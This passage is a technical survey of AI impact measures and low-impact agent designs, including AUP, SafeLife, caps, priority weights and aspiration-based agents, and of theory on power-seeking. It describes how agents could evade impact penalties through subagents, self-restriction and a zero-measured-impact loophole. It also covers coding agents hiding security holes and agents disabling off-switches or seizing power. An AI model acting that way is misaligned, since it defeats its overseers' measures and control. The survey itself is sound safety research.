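An inaction rollout corrects the comparison. The full AUP agent predicts what happens if it disables the switch and then does nothing until step 9, and compares this with doing nothing from the start. If it disables the switch, the agent is still on at step 9 and can collect 250 from then on. Otherwise it is off and can collect nothing, so the penalty is 250. If the scale stays at 249, the scaled penalty is about 0.67 for disabling the switch and another 0.67 for finishing the task. Together they exceed the task reward of 1, so the agent does nothing. In this simplified calculation, though, the agent would disable the switch again if λ were below about 0.5 or the task reward were large enough.

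### Building a subagent

An agent in these worlds has 20 steps, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stand still. If it behaves badly, that is informative about more capable agents too, because the objective rewards the bad behavior and a more capable agent with the same objective would have the same reason for it. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since the world may not contain a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues call their environments simplistic and say that avoiding the behaviors they tested for is a bare minimum.

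In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong considered what would happen if the agent could also build things. In *Appendix*, a post about how a subagent could get powerful, a robot earns its reward by pressing a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Any robot that steps into one of the teleporters in alcoves along the way can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The designers don't want the robot to gain this power, so they add an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting.

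At the start, the robot is two moves from a teleporter, so it could reach the red button in three moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable value for the auxiliary goal is 0.9³ = 0.73. If it moved one step closer, that value would rise to 0.9² = 0.81, and the robot would incur a penalty on the difference. If λ is large enough, the robot never moves closer and zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

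Now suppose the robot can assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby. The first robot stays two moves from a teleporter throughout. Its fastest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so its attainable value doesn't change and the penalty is zero. Once the second robot is running, the first does nothing forever, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes. The second robot steps into a teleporter, teleports to the blue button and presses it. This adds no penalty, because the penalty depends only on what the first robot could do. The plan scores better than the long walk as long as building the second robot is a few turns quicker than walking.

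A programmer can also keep a very capable subagent from affecting the measurement. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer treatment, describes a subagent programmed to do nothing for two turns and then do as it pleases. The measure is based on how well the first robot could do if it pursued the auxiliary goal from now on. The subagent can neither help nor hinder the robot during those two turns, so the measurement stays the same.

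Rollouts make it harder for an agent to lower its penalty by using a subagent. If the rollout follows some policy other than inaction, the subagent can help or obstruct the first robot as needed to keep the penalty low whenever the robot follows that policy, and act freely otherwise. This fails if the rollout assumes inaction, because the first robot really is doing nothing and the subagent cannot tell the imagined future from the actual one. The penalty then works much like the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists.

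Under the inaction baseline, Armstrong finds that a limit on gains in ability mostly fails, while a limit on losses holds up. The first robot has to keep its distance from the red button, because it must not become *able* to press it sooner than at the start. The subagent can walk right past the button, because its program doesn't let it press the button and the first robot can't order it to. By contrast, if the first robot gave away its legs, it could no longer reach the button, and it would be penalized for that loss unless it kept enough control over the subagent to have the button pressed. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP much more than RR, since AUP is meant to limit the agent's power and RR is meant to preserve its options.

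The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it without a second robot by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's example, a robot makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then pass close to the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

Some replies questioned how much freedom the subagent would have. In the comments on *Appendix*, Armstrong explained that the subagent shares the first agent's goal, including the penalty, but the penalty still refers to the first agent's abilities. The subagent can therefore gain power and keep the penalty low by helping or hindering the first agent. A commenter objected that if the subagent is going to weaken the first agent, building it should already incur a large penalty, unless the weakening is reversible. Armstrong replied, citing another post, that the subagent need not be constrained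 except on the first action. Turner accepted that an agent could make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its real power, and called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement."

One way to repair the measure is to use the task reward as the auxiliary goal. A subagent that kept the first robot's attainable task reward constant would then seem to defeat its own purpose. But under the stepwise baseline, the first robot can still do nothing once the subagent is running, and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. Another idea is to also count what other agents can do. A commenter on the longer post noted that the measure does not distinguish between subagents and people, so a penalty on other agents' abilities could give the robot a reason to stop people from becoming too capable. The commenter thought a robust measure would have to include details of the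 particular environment. Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures already worked in complex environments.

Armstrong's argument is theoretical. A person designed the subagent's program, and no learning agent discovered it. With many auxiliary goals, the program would have to keep the first agent's ability at each of them nearly constant, which is harder than with one red button. But the subagent plan only needs a better total score than the honest plan, so its penalty doesn't have to be zero. The subagent plan is a concrete version of the loophole plan, with a large real impact and almost no measured impact.

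### SafeLife

The best early evidence that AUP works in larger worlds comes from SafeLife, a test environment that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They wrote that RR and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An agent moves through the grid and creates or destroys cells. It may disturb a pattern just by walking up to it, and a small disturbance can spread.

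Turner and colleagues took up the challenge the next year with agents that earned reward for building patterns of gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

The researchers could not use random rewards over all states, as they had in the gridworlds, because SafeLife has billions of states and the agent would need far too much experience to learn the values. Instead, they recorded what an agent saw as it acted at random for 100,000 steps. They trained a network to compress each image into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain. The main agent then trained on the AUP reward, for 3.9 million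 steps in the standard set-up.

The comparison was with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
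| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers had tuned the settings only on the first of these tasks. An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent when removing red cells and when building among many green cells, but it earned less reward. In worlds that don't change by themselves, this penalty is close to the measure of side effects. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

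AUP leaves the agent freer because it penalizes reversible actions only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back again in at most k steps each way, then for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 its attainable value in the two states differs by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With the discount factor of 0.97 used in the SafeLife experiments, the difference is 2.9 for k = 3, compared with a maximum of about 33. An agent can therefore move a crate and put it back later while incurring only a small penalty.

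It is less clear how much of AUP's success is due to caution. It learned faster than PPO once its own training began, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also acted as a hint that made the task easier to learn. They were surprised that one auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, since more had helped in the gridworlds. The results also varied with the randomly generated worlds. In a separate sweep of settings on the easiest building task, the default version had just over half of PPO's side effects, not 28%. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

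Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues answer that this may be true of optimal policies but not of learned ones. This distinction also limits what SafeLife can show about the subagent argument. SafeLife's world was far larger than the gridworlds, but its agents were still ordinary learners trained for a few million steps, so they had little chance of finding an elaborate plan to get around the impact measure. An agent that could search for such plans might find one.

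### Difficulties still open in 2021

Lindner and colleagues' 2021 review of the field describes several problems with choosing a baseline for measuring impact. Doing nothing is not a safe default for a system that drives a car, and starting the comparison from the beginning of the episode doesn't help if the system takes over while the car is already moving. The designer would have to supply a policy known to be safe, which takes expertise and may not always be possible.

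Offsetting was also unsolved, since people want an agent to close the front door behind it but not to put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna's group later proposed combining the inaction baseline with a reward for every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of finishing the task. Second, many tasks have no clear point of completion. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being shut down. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from its other effects, which it may undo. They have an idea of how this might work for tasks with a definite goal state, but not for other tasks.

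Impact penalties also become harder to use as agents get better at prediction. In a chaotic world, every action eventually changes almost everything, so an agent that can foresee these changes gets a large penalty just for moving around. If λ is high, the agent does nothing, and if λ is low enough to let it act, the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures, since a step to the left may change next month's exact weather without changing the chance of a hurricane. Armstrong and Levinstein's original proposal used probabilities, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put the idea into practice.

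Rollouts also cause problems. If the rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after its next action, an agent about to jump has to evaluate the jump as if it won't try to land. Lindner and colleagues prefer to use the agent's actual policy in the rollout. Armstrong had also considered this, and found that once a subagent exists, using the actual policy amounts to using an inaction baseline, which does little to prevent gains in power.

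The example of a chemical plant shows the most direct way for an agent to lower its measured impact. The agent earns reward for production and incurs a penalty, weighted by λ, for the mass of waste. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, but one releases ten tons of oxygen and the other releases two tons of poison. For any λ above zero, the agent prefers the poison. Raising λ strengthens this preference until the agent shuts the plant down. The designer asked for less waste by mass and the agent delivers it, so the agent isn't exploiting an obscure flaw.

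### Later tests with language models

By 2026 much of the work on side effects concerned language models that act through software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects this work with RR and with earlier attempts to teach agents which actions are reversible. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies tasks in which just reading an item can permanently remove an option that the agent needs later. Most tests of tool use miss this side effect because they look at actions that change something, such as sending or deleting, and treat unnecessary reading as wasted effort at worst.

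Overman and Bayati apply a penalty modeled on AUP to such agents, replacing the auxiliary Q-values with scores from a panel of weaker language models. The penalty on an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. After each decision, the system observes whether harm occurred, raises λ if it did and lowers it slightly if it didn't. In a coding benchmark and in text adventure games, the rate of violations stayed close to the target. Adjusting λ this way removes much of the guesswork in choosing it, but the method requires a default action that is actually harmless and feedback about what went wrong. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls the long-run rate of violations.

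The coding experiment did little to optimize against the penalty. One model wrote three versions of each piece of code, sometimes with secret instructions to hide a security hole in one of them, and the system chose the version with the best penalized score. Nobody trained the coding model to get low penalties. Training on the penalized score would encourage a model to write security holes that the panel rates the same as the default. Overman and Bayati show that the less the panel's scores differ between a harmful action and the default, the higher λ has to be to rule that action out, and no λ is high enough if the scores are identical.

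## Penalties, hard limits and strict priorities compared

A designer with an impact measure that distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones must still decide how to use it. Designers usually subtract λd from the reward, but they could also forbid every plan above a certain impact or rank low impact ahead of the task.

### A price or a cap

A penalized agent picks the plan a with the highest r(a) − λd(a). An agent with a cap C picks the plan with the highest r(a) among those with d(a) ≤ C. Suppose there are three plans:

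| Plan | Reward | Impact | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5λ |
| Drastic | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |

The modest plan beats doing nothing only if the penalty weight λ is below 0.8, and it beats the drastic plan only if λ is above 1.2, so the agent never chooses it at any λ. The agent takes the drastic plan when λ is below 1 and does nothing when λ is above 1. With a cap of 0.5 on impact instead of a penalty, the agent takes the modest plan.

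The modest plan has half the impact of the drastic one but earns less than half the reward. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the drastic plan and doing nothing would have the same expected impact as the modest plan, 0.5, and a higher expected reward, also 0.5. Since the penalty subtracts the same amount for every unit of impact, the coin toss scores higher than the modest plan. People might still prefer the modest plan if an impact of 1 is a disaster and an impact of 0.5 is a nuisance. The cap therefore has to apply to each plan separately, since a cap on expected impact would allow the coin toss.

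*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) proves that if some λ selects a plan, some cap selects it too. (TurnTrout is Turner's online name.) The three plans show that the converse is false, so a cap gives the designer a wider choice of outcomes.

But a cap can fail where a penalty succeeds. In the vase and omelette example, where each breakage counted as one unit of impact, a moderate λ protected the vase and still allowed the omelette. No single cap does both. If the cap is 1 or more, the agent walks through the vase to save two steps, and if the cap is below 1, the agent can't make the omelette. The agent isn't penalized for impact within the cap, so it will use its whole allowance for the smallest gain in reward.

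A commenter on the post, Donald Hobson, preferred a cap on impact. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would be chosen despite the penalty. TurnTrout replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1. With that bound, the penalty itself caps measured impact at 1/λ.

Naiff and Goel suggest borrowing from the economics of risk and return. The agent would consider only plans on the efficient frontier, where no other plan offers more value without more impact. All three plans in the table are on that frontier, so the designer would still need some way to choose among them.

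### How strict to be

Armstrong and Levinstein worried that a designer who lowers λ step by step could skip the whole safe range. TurnTrout works out a condition under which this can't happen. At a very high λ, the agent picks the best of the plans with the least impact, which usually means doing nothing. At a very low λ, it behaves like an ordinary maximizer. In between, it prefers a plan with more reward and more impact once λ falls below

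(extra reward) / (extra impact)

where "extra" means compared with the plan it would otherwise choose. The post illustrates this with odd jobs. Reward is money, impact is time, and λ is what an hour is worth to the worker. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The newspaper route pays $11.25 an hour on average, but it is the better choice only if an hour is worth less than $8.33, because the three extra hours bring in just $25.

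For the safety condition, suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing has no impact. The plans the designer considers reasonable earn between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1, while every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. If λ is below 0.3, the best reasonable plan scores more than 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is higher than the score of any plan that earns too little to be useful. If λ is above 0.1, a catastrophe scores less than 1 − 1 = 0, which is worse than doing nothing. So for any λ between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent does something useful without causing a catastrophe. A designer who starts above this range and repeatedly halves λ can't skip it, because its upper end is three times its lower end.

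In general, this factor is at least

(smallest catastrophic impact / largest reasonable impact) · (best reasonable reward − worst reasonable reward)

which here is 10 · 0.3 = 3. One can improve the estimate by comparing a catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. The catastrophe then wins only if λ is below 0.6/9, or about 0.067, and the factor rises to 4.5.

The designer also has to start with a high enough λ. A team might arbitrarily start at λ = 1 without knowing whether that is already too low. TurnTrout recommends starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time.

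If the condition holds, this procedure answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry, and the designer can apply it without listing every plan. But the ratio of 10 is an informal estimate, as TurnTrout acknowledges, and it refers to measured impact. The loophole plan described earlier does great damage with a measured impact of 0, so it violates the condition, and lowering λ slowly doesn't protect against it. Naiff and Goel add that designers might leave the safe range without noticing, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designers don't. Naiff and Goel consider the choice of λ an open problem even for a correct impact measure.

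### Safety terms that outrank the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives low impact a fixed place in a ranking. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In the simplest version, an assistant makes a single move. It can act immediately, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It can also send messages, and neither the assistant nor the person can observe everything. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, which Nayebi calls heads:

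U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

- U₁, for deference, is 1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
- U₂ is minus the change in the estimated probability that the off-switch works.
- U₃ is 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ is minus an AUP penalty between 0 and 1.
- U₅ is the usefulness of the outcome for the task, between −B and B.

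The penalty in U₄ extends AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The assistant calculates each auxiliary utility's average value under its beliefs before and after the move, and the penalty is the mean absolute difference across these utilities. If one auxiliary utility is 1 when the power supply works and 0 otherwise, and the assistant's confidence in the supply drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the difference for that utility is 0.2. These utilities measure the value of the state itself, whereas the original AUP uses how well the agent could do from that state.

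The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B · α₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + B · α₅

α₄ > 2B · α₅ / m

Here m is the smallest positive penalty the impact measure can return. If B = 1, m = 0.1 and α₅ = 1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. The best and worst task outcomes then differ by 2, while the smallest impact subtracts 21 · 0.1 = 2.1. So no success at the task can outweigh any impact, as strict priority requires.

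Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the off-switch working, says only true things, incurs no impact penalty and does the task as well as those limits allow. The proof replaces one bad choice at a time. For example, if an assistant sometimes acts without approval, making it wait instead gains 2 · 34 = 68 from U₁ and loses at most 2 · 22 + 21 + 2 = 67 from the other terms, so such an assistant can't be optimal.

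The proof assumes that the assistant always has a true message that leads to no impact penalty, but many tasks have no such message. If the person's approval leads to breaking eggs, and the auxiliary utilities register this, the value of the omelette can never outweigh the penalty. The assistant would then prefer true statements that make the person more likely to refuse. Strict priority here has the same effect as a very high λ. The smallest nonzero penalty, m, must also be well above zero. With m = 0.001, α₄ must exceed 2,000, and if penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

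A second theorem allows for errors. It limits the probability of a safety failure to a constant times

(shortfall in planning) + 4 · (largest error in the weighted sum)

For the weights above, the constant is about 11, so a planning shortfall of 0.01 allows failures up to 11% of the time. Nayebi's abstract describes the errors in the heads as mean-squared, a kind of average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history, which rules out the loophole plan by assumption.

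The theorem for several rounds requires three safety margins to exceed what all later rounds could be worth. Nayebi notes that raising α₁ is not enough if the discount factor γ is ½ or more, and suggests clipping rewards. But the condition is stricter and requires γ to be below 1/9. The margin for impact is less than α₄, and it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is more than 4α₄, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1. The AUP gridworld agents had a discount factor of 0.996.

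This assistant maximizes a single number, the weighted sum, although Nayebi contrasts the design with agents that maximize a single reward. The upper bound on its failures rises when its planning falls short of the optimum, so deliberately choosing a less than optimal action would weaken its safety guarantee.

### Aspirations instead of maximization

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig, studies agents that don't maximize. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* (2024) sets out the project's main hypothesis, that nobody should allow a very capable AI to maximize any function of the state or history of the world. This rules out maximizing the penalized objective r − λd, whatever d measures, but not optimizing a function of the agent's own policy, such as how random its choices are.

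A person gives such an agent an aspiration, meaning a range of acceptable results. In the simplest case, the aspiration is a single target for an expected value, and *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* proves that the agent meets this target whenever it is feasible. Suppose the target is 4 cups of tea. The agent freely picks one action, after which it could expect anything from 5 to 10 cups, then picks a second to balance it, after which it could expect 0 to 3. It takes each action with probability ½, aiming for 5 cups after the first or 3 after the second, so it expects 4 overall. It then repeats the procedure at the next step with 5 or 3 as its new target.

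Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend this to several quantities at once. A person could ask for a total of ten apples and oranges at no more than €1 each. The agent calculates which combinations of expected totals are still possible and chooses actions that keep an acceptable one achievable, without ever combining the quantities into one score. The proof covers finite worlds in which no state occurs twice and the agent knows all the probabilities.

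Impact can be one of the quantities. In the three-plan example, a person could ask for an expected reward of at least 0.4 and an expected impact of at most 0.5. The modest plan meets this request, but so does tossing a coin to choose between the drastic plan and doing nothing. The method also allows the person to limit the probability of an impact above 0.5 to, say, 1%, which would exclude the coin toss.

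An aspiration usually leaves many ways to fulfill it, and the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion that Dima and colleagues propose is how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state if it tried. An impact measure would also fit here. They advise against minimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the dangers of optimization. Instead, the agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

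exp(−κ · g(a))

where g(a) is the weighted total of the criteria and κ determines how strongly the agent favors low values.

Suppose g is measured impact and κ = 5. A loophole with a measured impact of 0 is then e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary action with an impact of 0.2. The agent takes the loophole 73% of the time if there is one ordinary action, and 0.3% of the time if there are 1,000. An agent that minimized g would take the loophole every time in both cases. As with a quantilizer, the protection depends on harmful options being rare among those the agent considers.

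The project describes itself as exploratory and leaves open whether such an agent might get another system to do the maximizing for it.

### Softly maximizing human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) changes both the objective and the choice rule. Its robot has no task. It tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goals they actually have. The measure draws on relative reachability and AUP, but it concerns people's abilities instead of the agent's and rewards gains.

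A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach, and V(g) is the probability that the person would reach g if they tried. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

The exponent can be any number above 1, and the experiment uses 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, has log₂(4 · ¼) = 0 bits, so the measure favors reliable options. When the robot combines people's power into a total, it gives more weight to those with little power. No gain for someone who already has a choice between two options can make up for taking away another person's last such choice.

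The robot chooses action a with a probability proportional to

(−Q(a))^(−κ)

where Q(a) is the long-term value of the action for human power and is always negative. Heitzig and Potham keep κ finite partly so that the robot explores and partly because their measure may miss some important aspect of power, which a full maximizer could drive to an extreme. With κ = 5, an action with a value of −1 is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as one with a value of −2.

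This restrains the robot less when the error is larger. A flaw in the measure that raises an action's value from −1.1 to −1 multiplies the odds that the robot picks it by only 1.6, but one that raises the value from −1 to −0.01 multiplies those odds by ten billion, so the robot will almost certainly take the action. Soft choice also makes the robot likely to miss the best action when there are many poor options. With one action worth −1 and 1,000 worth −2, it takes the best one only 3% of the time.

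In a small gridworld, a locked door stood between a person and a green square. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody told it that the person wanted to reach the square. Heitzig and Potham also analyzed simple situations on paper and found less welcome incentives. The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. If it considered itself very useful, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. These incentives come from the objective, and a softer choice rule only makes the robot follow them less consistently.

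### The three tests

The designs compare as follows on the three tests for limited optimization:

| Design | Always takes the top plan? | Extreme plans stay rare? | Effect of a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | yes | no | can decide the choice |
| Cap | yes, among plans under the cap | no, if the measure misses their impact | can decide the choice or let a plan in under the cap |
| Nayebi's priorities | yes | no, if a safety term misses the harm | can decide the choice, but a task error can't outweigh a correct safety term |
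| Aspirations with soft safety criteria | no | only if they are rare among the actions considered | usually small |
| Soft maximization of human power | no | no fixed limit | a 1% error in value changes the odds by about 5% |

An aspiration-based agent has little reason to seek out errors in its task measure, because it isn't looking for high values. Overrating a plan makes it no more attractive to the agent than underrating it would.

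### A limit on training

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization itself. Its first premise is that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model's capacity, the data and the computing time are all finite. Its second is that the objective only approximates what the developers want.

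Recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law suggests that the effect of selecting models for higher scores depends on extreme cases. Selection keeps helping if the true goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy between score and goal, but if the discrepancy has the heavier tail, more selection eventually stops helping or makes the true outcome worse. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure the discrepancy or calculate in advance where the score will stop being a good guide. Maier and colleagues expect that capable agents past this point would resist correction, so developers couldn't find it by trial and error. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

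The mathematical results cover only certain families of distributions. The claim that general-purpose AI falls into the harmful case is a judgment, based on the many ways a score can depart from what people want. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in two reward models, though they looked at the scores of texts, not of whole trained models. The argument supports optimizing less, but it doesn't establish how much less, because nobody can tell how large a margin a given limit leaves without locating the breaking point.

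It also casts doubt on the procedure for relaxing λ, which relies on every catastrophe having at least some minimum measured impact. That minimum depends on the gap between the measure and what people care about, and Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't characterize such gaps for general-purpose systems.

Limiting training doesn't determine how the finished system chooses. A network that learned to plan before training stopped could still take the highest-scoring plan every time, and a small error in its scoring could change which plan scores highest. Neither early stopping nor a smaller network bounds the probability of an extreme plan the way a quantilizer does.

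## Power-seeking as the target of the penalty

An agent rewarded only for making paperclips still has an instrumental incentive to gain power, because money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

By 2020 Turner had concluded that an impact penalty should mainly counter the incentive to gain power. If the penalty is on physical change, the agent still looks for the best plan that avoids it, and nobody can be sure that every disastrous plan is penalized. Turner wanted the agent to have no reason to look for disastrous plans that escape the penalty. The designer would then not need to know what people value or track distant effects. For example, rearranging stars that nobody can reach is an enormous physical change, but it hardly affects what the agent can do.

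### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take a probability distribution over reward functions R and write V_R(s) for the best return the agent could get on R from state s. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

where E averages over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

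Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been permanently shut off stays in one state and collects the same R at every step. V_R(s) − R(s) is then γR/(1 − γ), so POWER is the average of R, or 0.5. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it chooses the larger of two random rewards, and POWER is 2/3. With ten such states to choose from, POWER is 10/11, or about 0.91.

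Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with random auxiliary goals comes close to penalizing changes in POWER, but it is stricter. If an action raises the agent's attainable return on one goal by 3 and lowers it on another by 3, the average stays the same, but AUP penalizes both changes. If the agent's value estimates are right and the auxiliary goals represent the whole distribution, it can't gain POWER without a penalty, because the average absolute change is never smaller than the change in the average.

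Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, this usually means avoiding shutdown. "Most" refers to a count of the ways to assign rewards to states. In an example from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Pac-Man chooses between a ghost, which kills him, and two kinds of fruit. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and four of them make a fruit better than death. The theorem generalizes this count to every reward function and all the ways of swapping its values among the states.

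The same reasoning suggests that under most reward functions, an agent would avoid breaking a vase right away, because breaking it closes off options. So keeping options open can look like caution or like power-seeking, depending on which options the agent keeps.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020) states: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

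A goal counts as aligned here if people would want what its optimal policies do, counting only those that stay optimal as the agent cares more and more about the distant future. A catastrophe is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. Turner rests the conjecture on two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain fairly good as long as they control the future, because with time, energy and resources they can recover from most things. The second is that, realistically, an agent has reason to take that control away only if doing so serves its own goal. Two agents that are each rewarded for their own power have identical reward functions, but each would still gain by taking power from the other, because most goals need resources that only one of them can use.

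The conjecture is informal, and Turner lists exceptions. An AI whose goal is best achieved by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. A goal of hurting people leads to catastrophe directly, without the AI seeking power first. An AI that mismanages a power grid could set off a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture also concerns optimal policies in the real world or a similarly complex environment, and it covers one capable AI at a time, not what happens when many people deploy such systems.

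Turner argues for penalizing power because an agent with no incentive to gain it should not have a catastrophic optimal policy. This would follow if power-seeking were the only cause of catastrophic policies, but the conjecture is only that it tends to be the cause. Suppose 100 unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, 95 of them because of power-seeking. A perfect penalty on power would still leave five goals with catastrophic optimal policies. An imperfect penalty would also turn the other 95 goals into new objectives, whose optimal policies exploit any error in the measure of power.

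Turner was more cautious in the 2022 thesis. It treats reducing impact and understanding power-seeking as separate research problems and presents AUP as a contribution to the first. Turner acknowledges that the thesis contains no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

Such a penalty also holds back agents with good goals. An AI meant to stop dangerous AIs needs power to do it. Turner therefore thought people could get useful work out of AUP agents but couldn't ask one to secure the future single-handedly.

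### Penalizing gains at the agent's own goal

To adapt AUP to very capable agents, Turner started with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on, which seemed a good proxy for power. But a clever agent could defeat this measure, much as Armstrong's robot did, by building a machine that would limit it to its original chance of survival whenever it pursued survival for its own sake. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same no matter how much power it gained for its real goal.

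Turner's main fix was to use the task reward R itself as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power to get more R, so it should be penalized for becoming more able to get R. Turner argues that it doesn't matter that the agent actually maximizes R minus the penalty. The penalty only subtracts, so the most penalized reward the agent can get is never more than the most R it can get, and limiting its ability to get R limits both.

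AUP's usual comparison includes the reward for the current step, which would penalize the agent for doing its task, so Turner next compared only the states that each action leads to. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if taking the most reward available in a single step is safe. Turner also stopped penalizing losses, since a cautious agent often has to pass up chances to get more R.

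The last change concerned the scale. The old one grew with the agent's abilities, so the penalty shrank as the agent became more powerful. Turner suspected that an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 of the highest possible value just by being useful and taking basic precautions, whereas going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably meant taking power away from people. The new version therefore divides by what the agent loses if it idles for one step:

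R(s, a) − λ · max(E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here s_a and s_∅ are the states after taking action a and after doing nothing, and V and Q are the agent's best attainable returns on R. If doing nothing is optimal, the denominator is zero and the agent does nothing.

In the off-switch gridworld, an agent with this reward resists shutdown only if λ is at most 0.125, whereas the earlier model-free agent resisted for any λ up to 1. This was the only test of the new formula, and Turner considered it a sanity check. Armstrong found that the agent could still escape the penalty by building a subagent. At the end of his series of posts, Turner gave a 25% chance that there is a simple formula for an objective that avoids catastrophe. He gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman agents, it is better to penalize gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal than gains in its ability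 to achieve other goals.

### Outweighing an incentive

A penalty on power counts against plans that gain it, but power remains useful for the task. When a commenter worried that an AUP agent couldn't even read a materials science textbook to design a better solar cell, Turner replied that the agent weighs its objective against the power it gains, and prefers plans that don't gain more than they need. The agent therefore still has an incentive to gain power, and acts on it whenever the reward is high enough for the given λ.

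For example, suppose that γ = 0.99 in Turner's last formula and the agent can spend one step seizing a factory, which will yield 100 on the next step. If the agent does nothing, it can still seize the factory one step later, so its attainable return is 0.99 · 100 = 99. After seizing it, the attainable return is 100, a difference of 1. The denominator is 99 − 0.99 · 99 = 0.99, so the penalty is about 1.01λ. The seizure is worth 99 − 1.01λ to the agent, which is positive for any λ below 98.

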